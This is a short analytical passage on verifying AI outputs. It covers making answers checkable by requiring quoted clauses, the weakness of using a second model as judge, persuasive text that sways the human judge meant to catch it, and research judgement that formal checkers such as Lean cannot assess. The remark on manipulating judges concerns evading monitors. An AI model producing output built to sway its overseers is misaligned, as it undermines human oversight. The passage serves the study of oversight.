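The check covers a large part of what the user needs in the first three tasks, but only a side issue in the others. Users can sometimes make an answer easier to check by changing the request. For example, someone who asks whether a contract allows early cancellation can require the model to quote the relevant clause. A program can then confirm that the quoted clause is in the contract, although a lawyer still has to decide whether another clause overrides it.

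Using a second model as the judge puts its weights in the TCB and brings back the problems of a monitor that is right only most of the time. When the task is persuasion, the text is designed to change the judge's mind, so a human judge may approve it because of the manipulation they were meant to detect.

Research judgement is hard to check because the outcome may take years to appear, and nobody sees what would have happened if the researchers had chosen differently. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of OpenAI's manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one of those had a Lean proof. Lean could in principle check all thirty manuscripts, but it could not have determined which ones were relevant.
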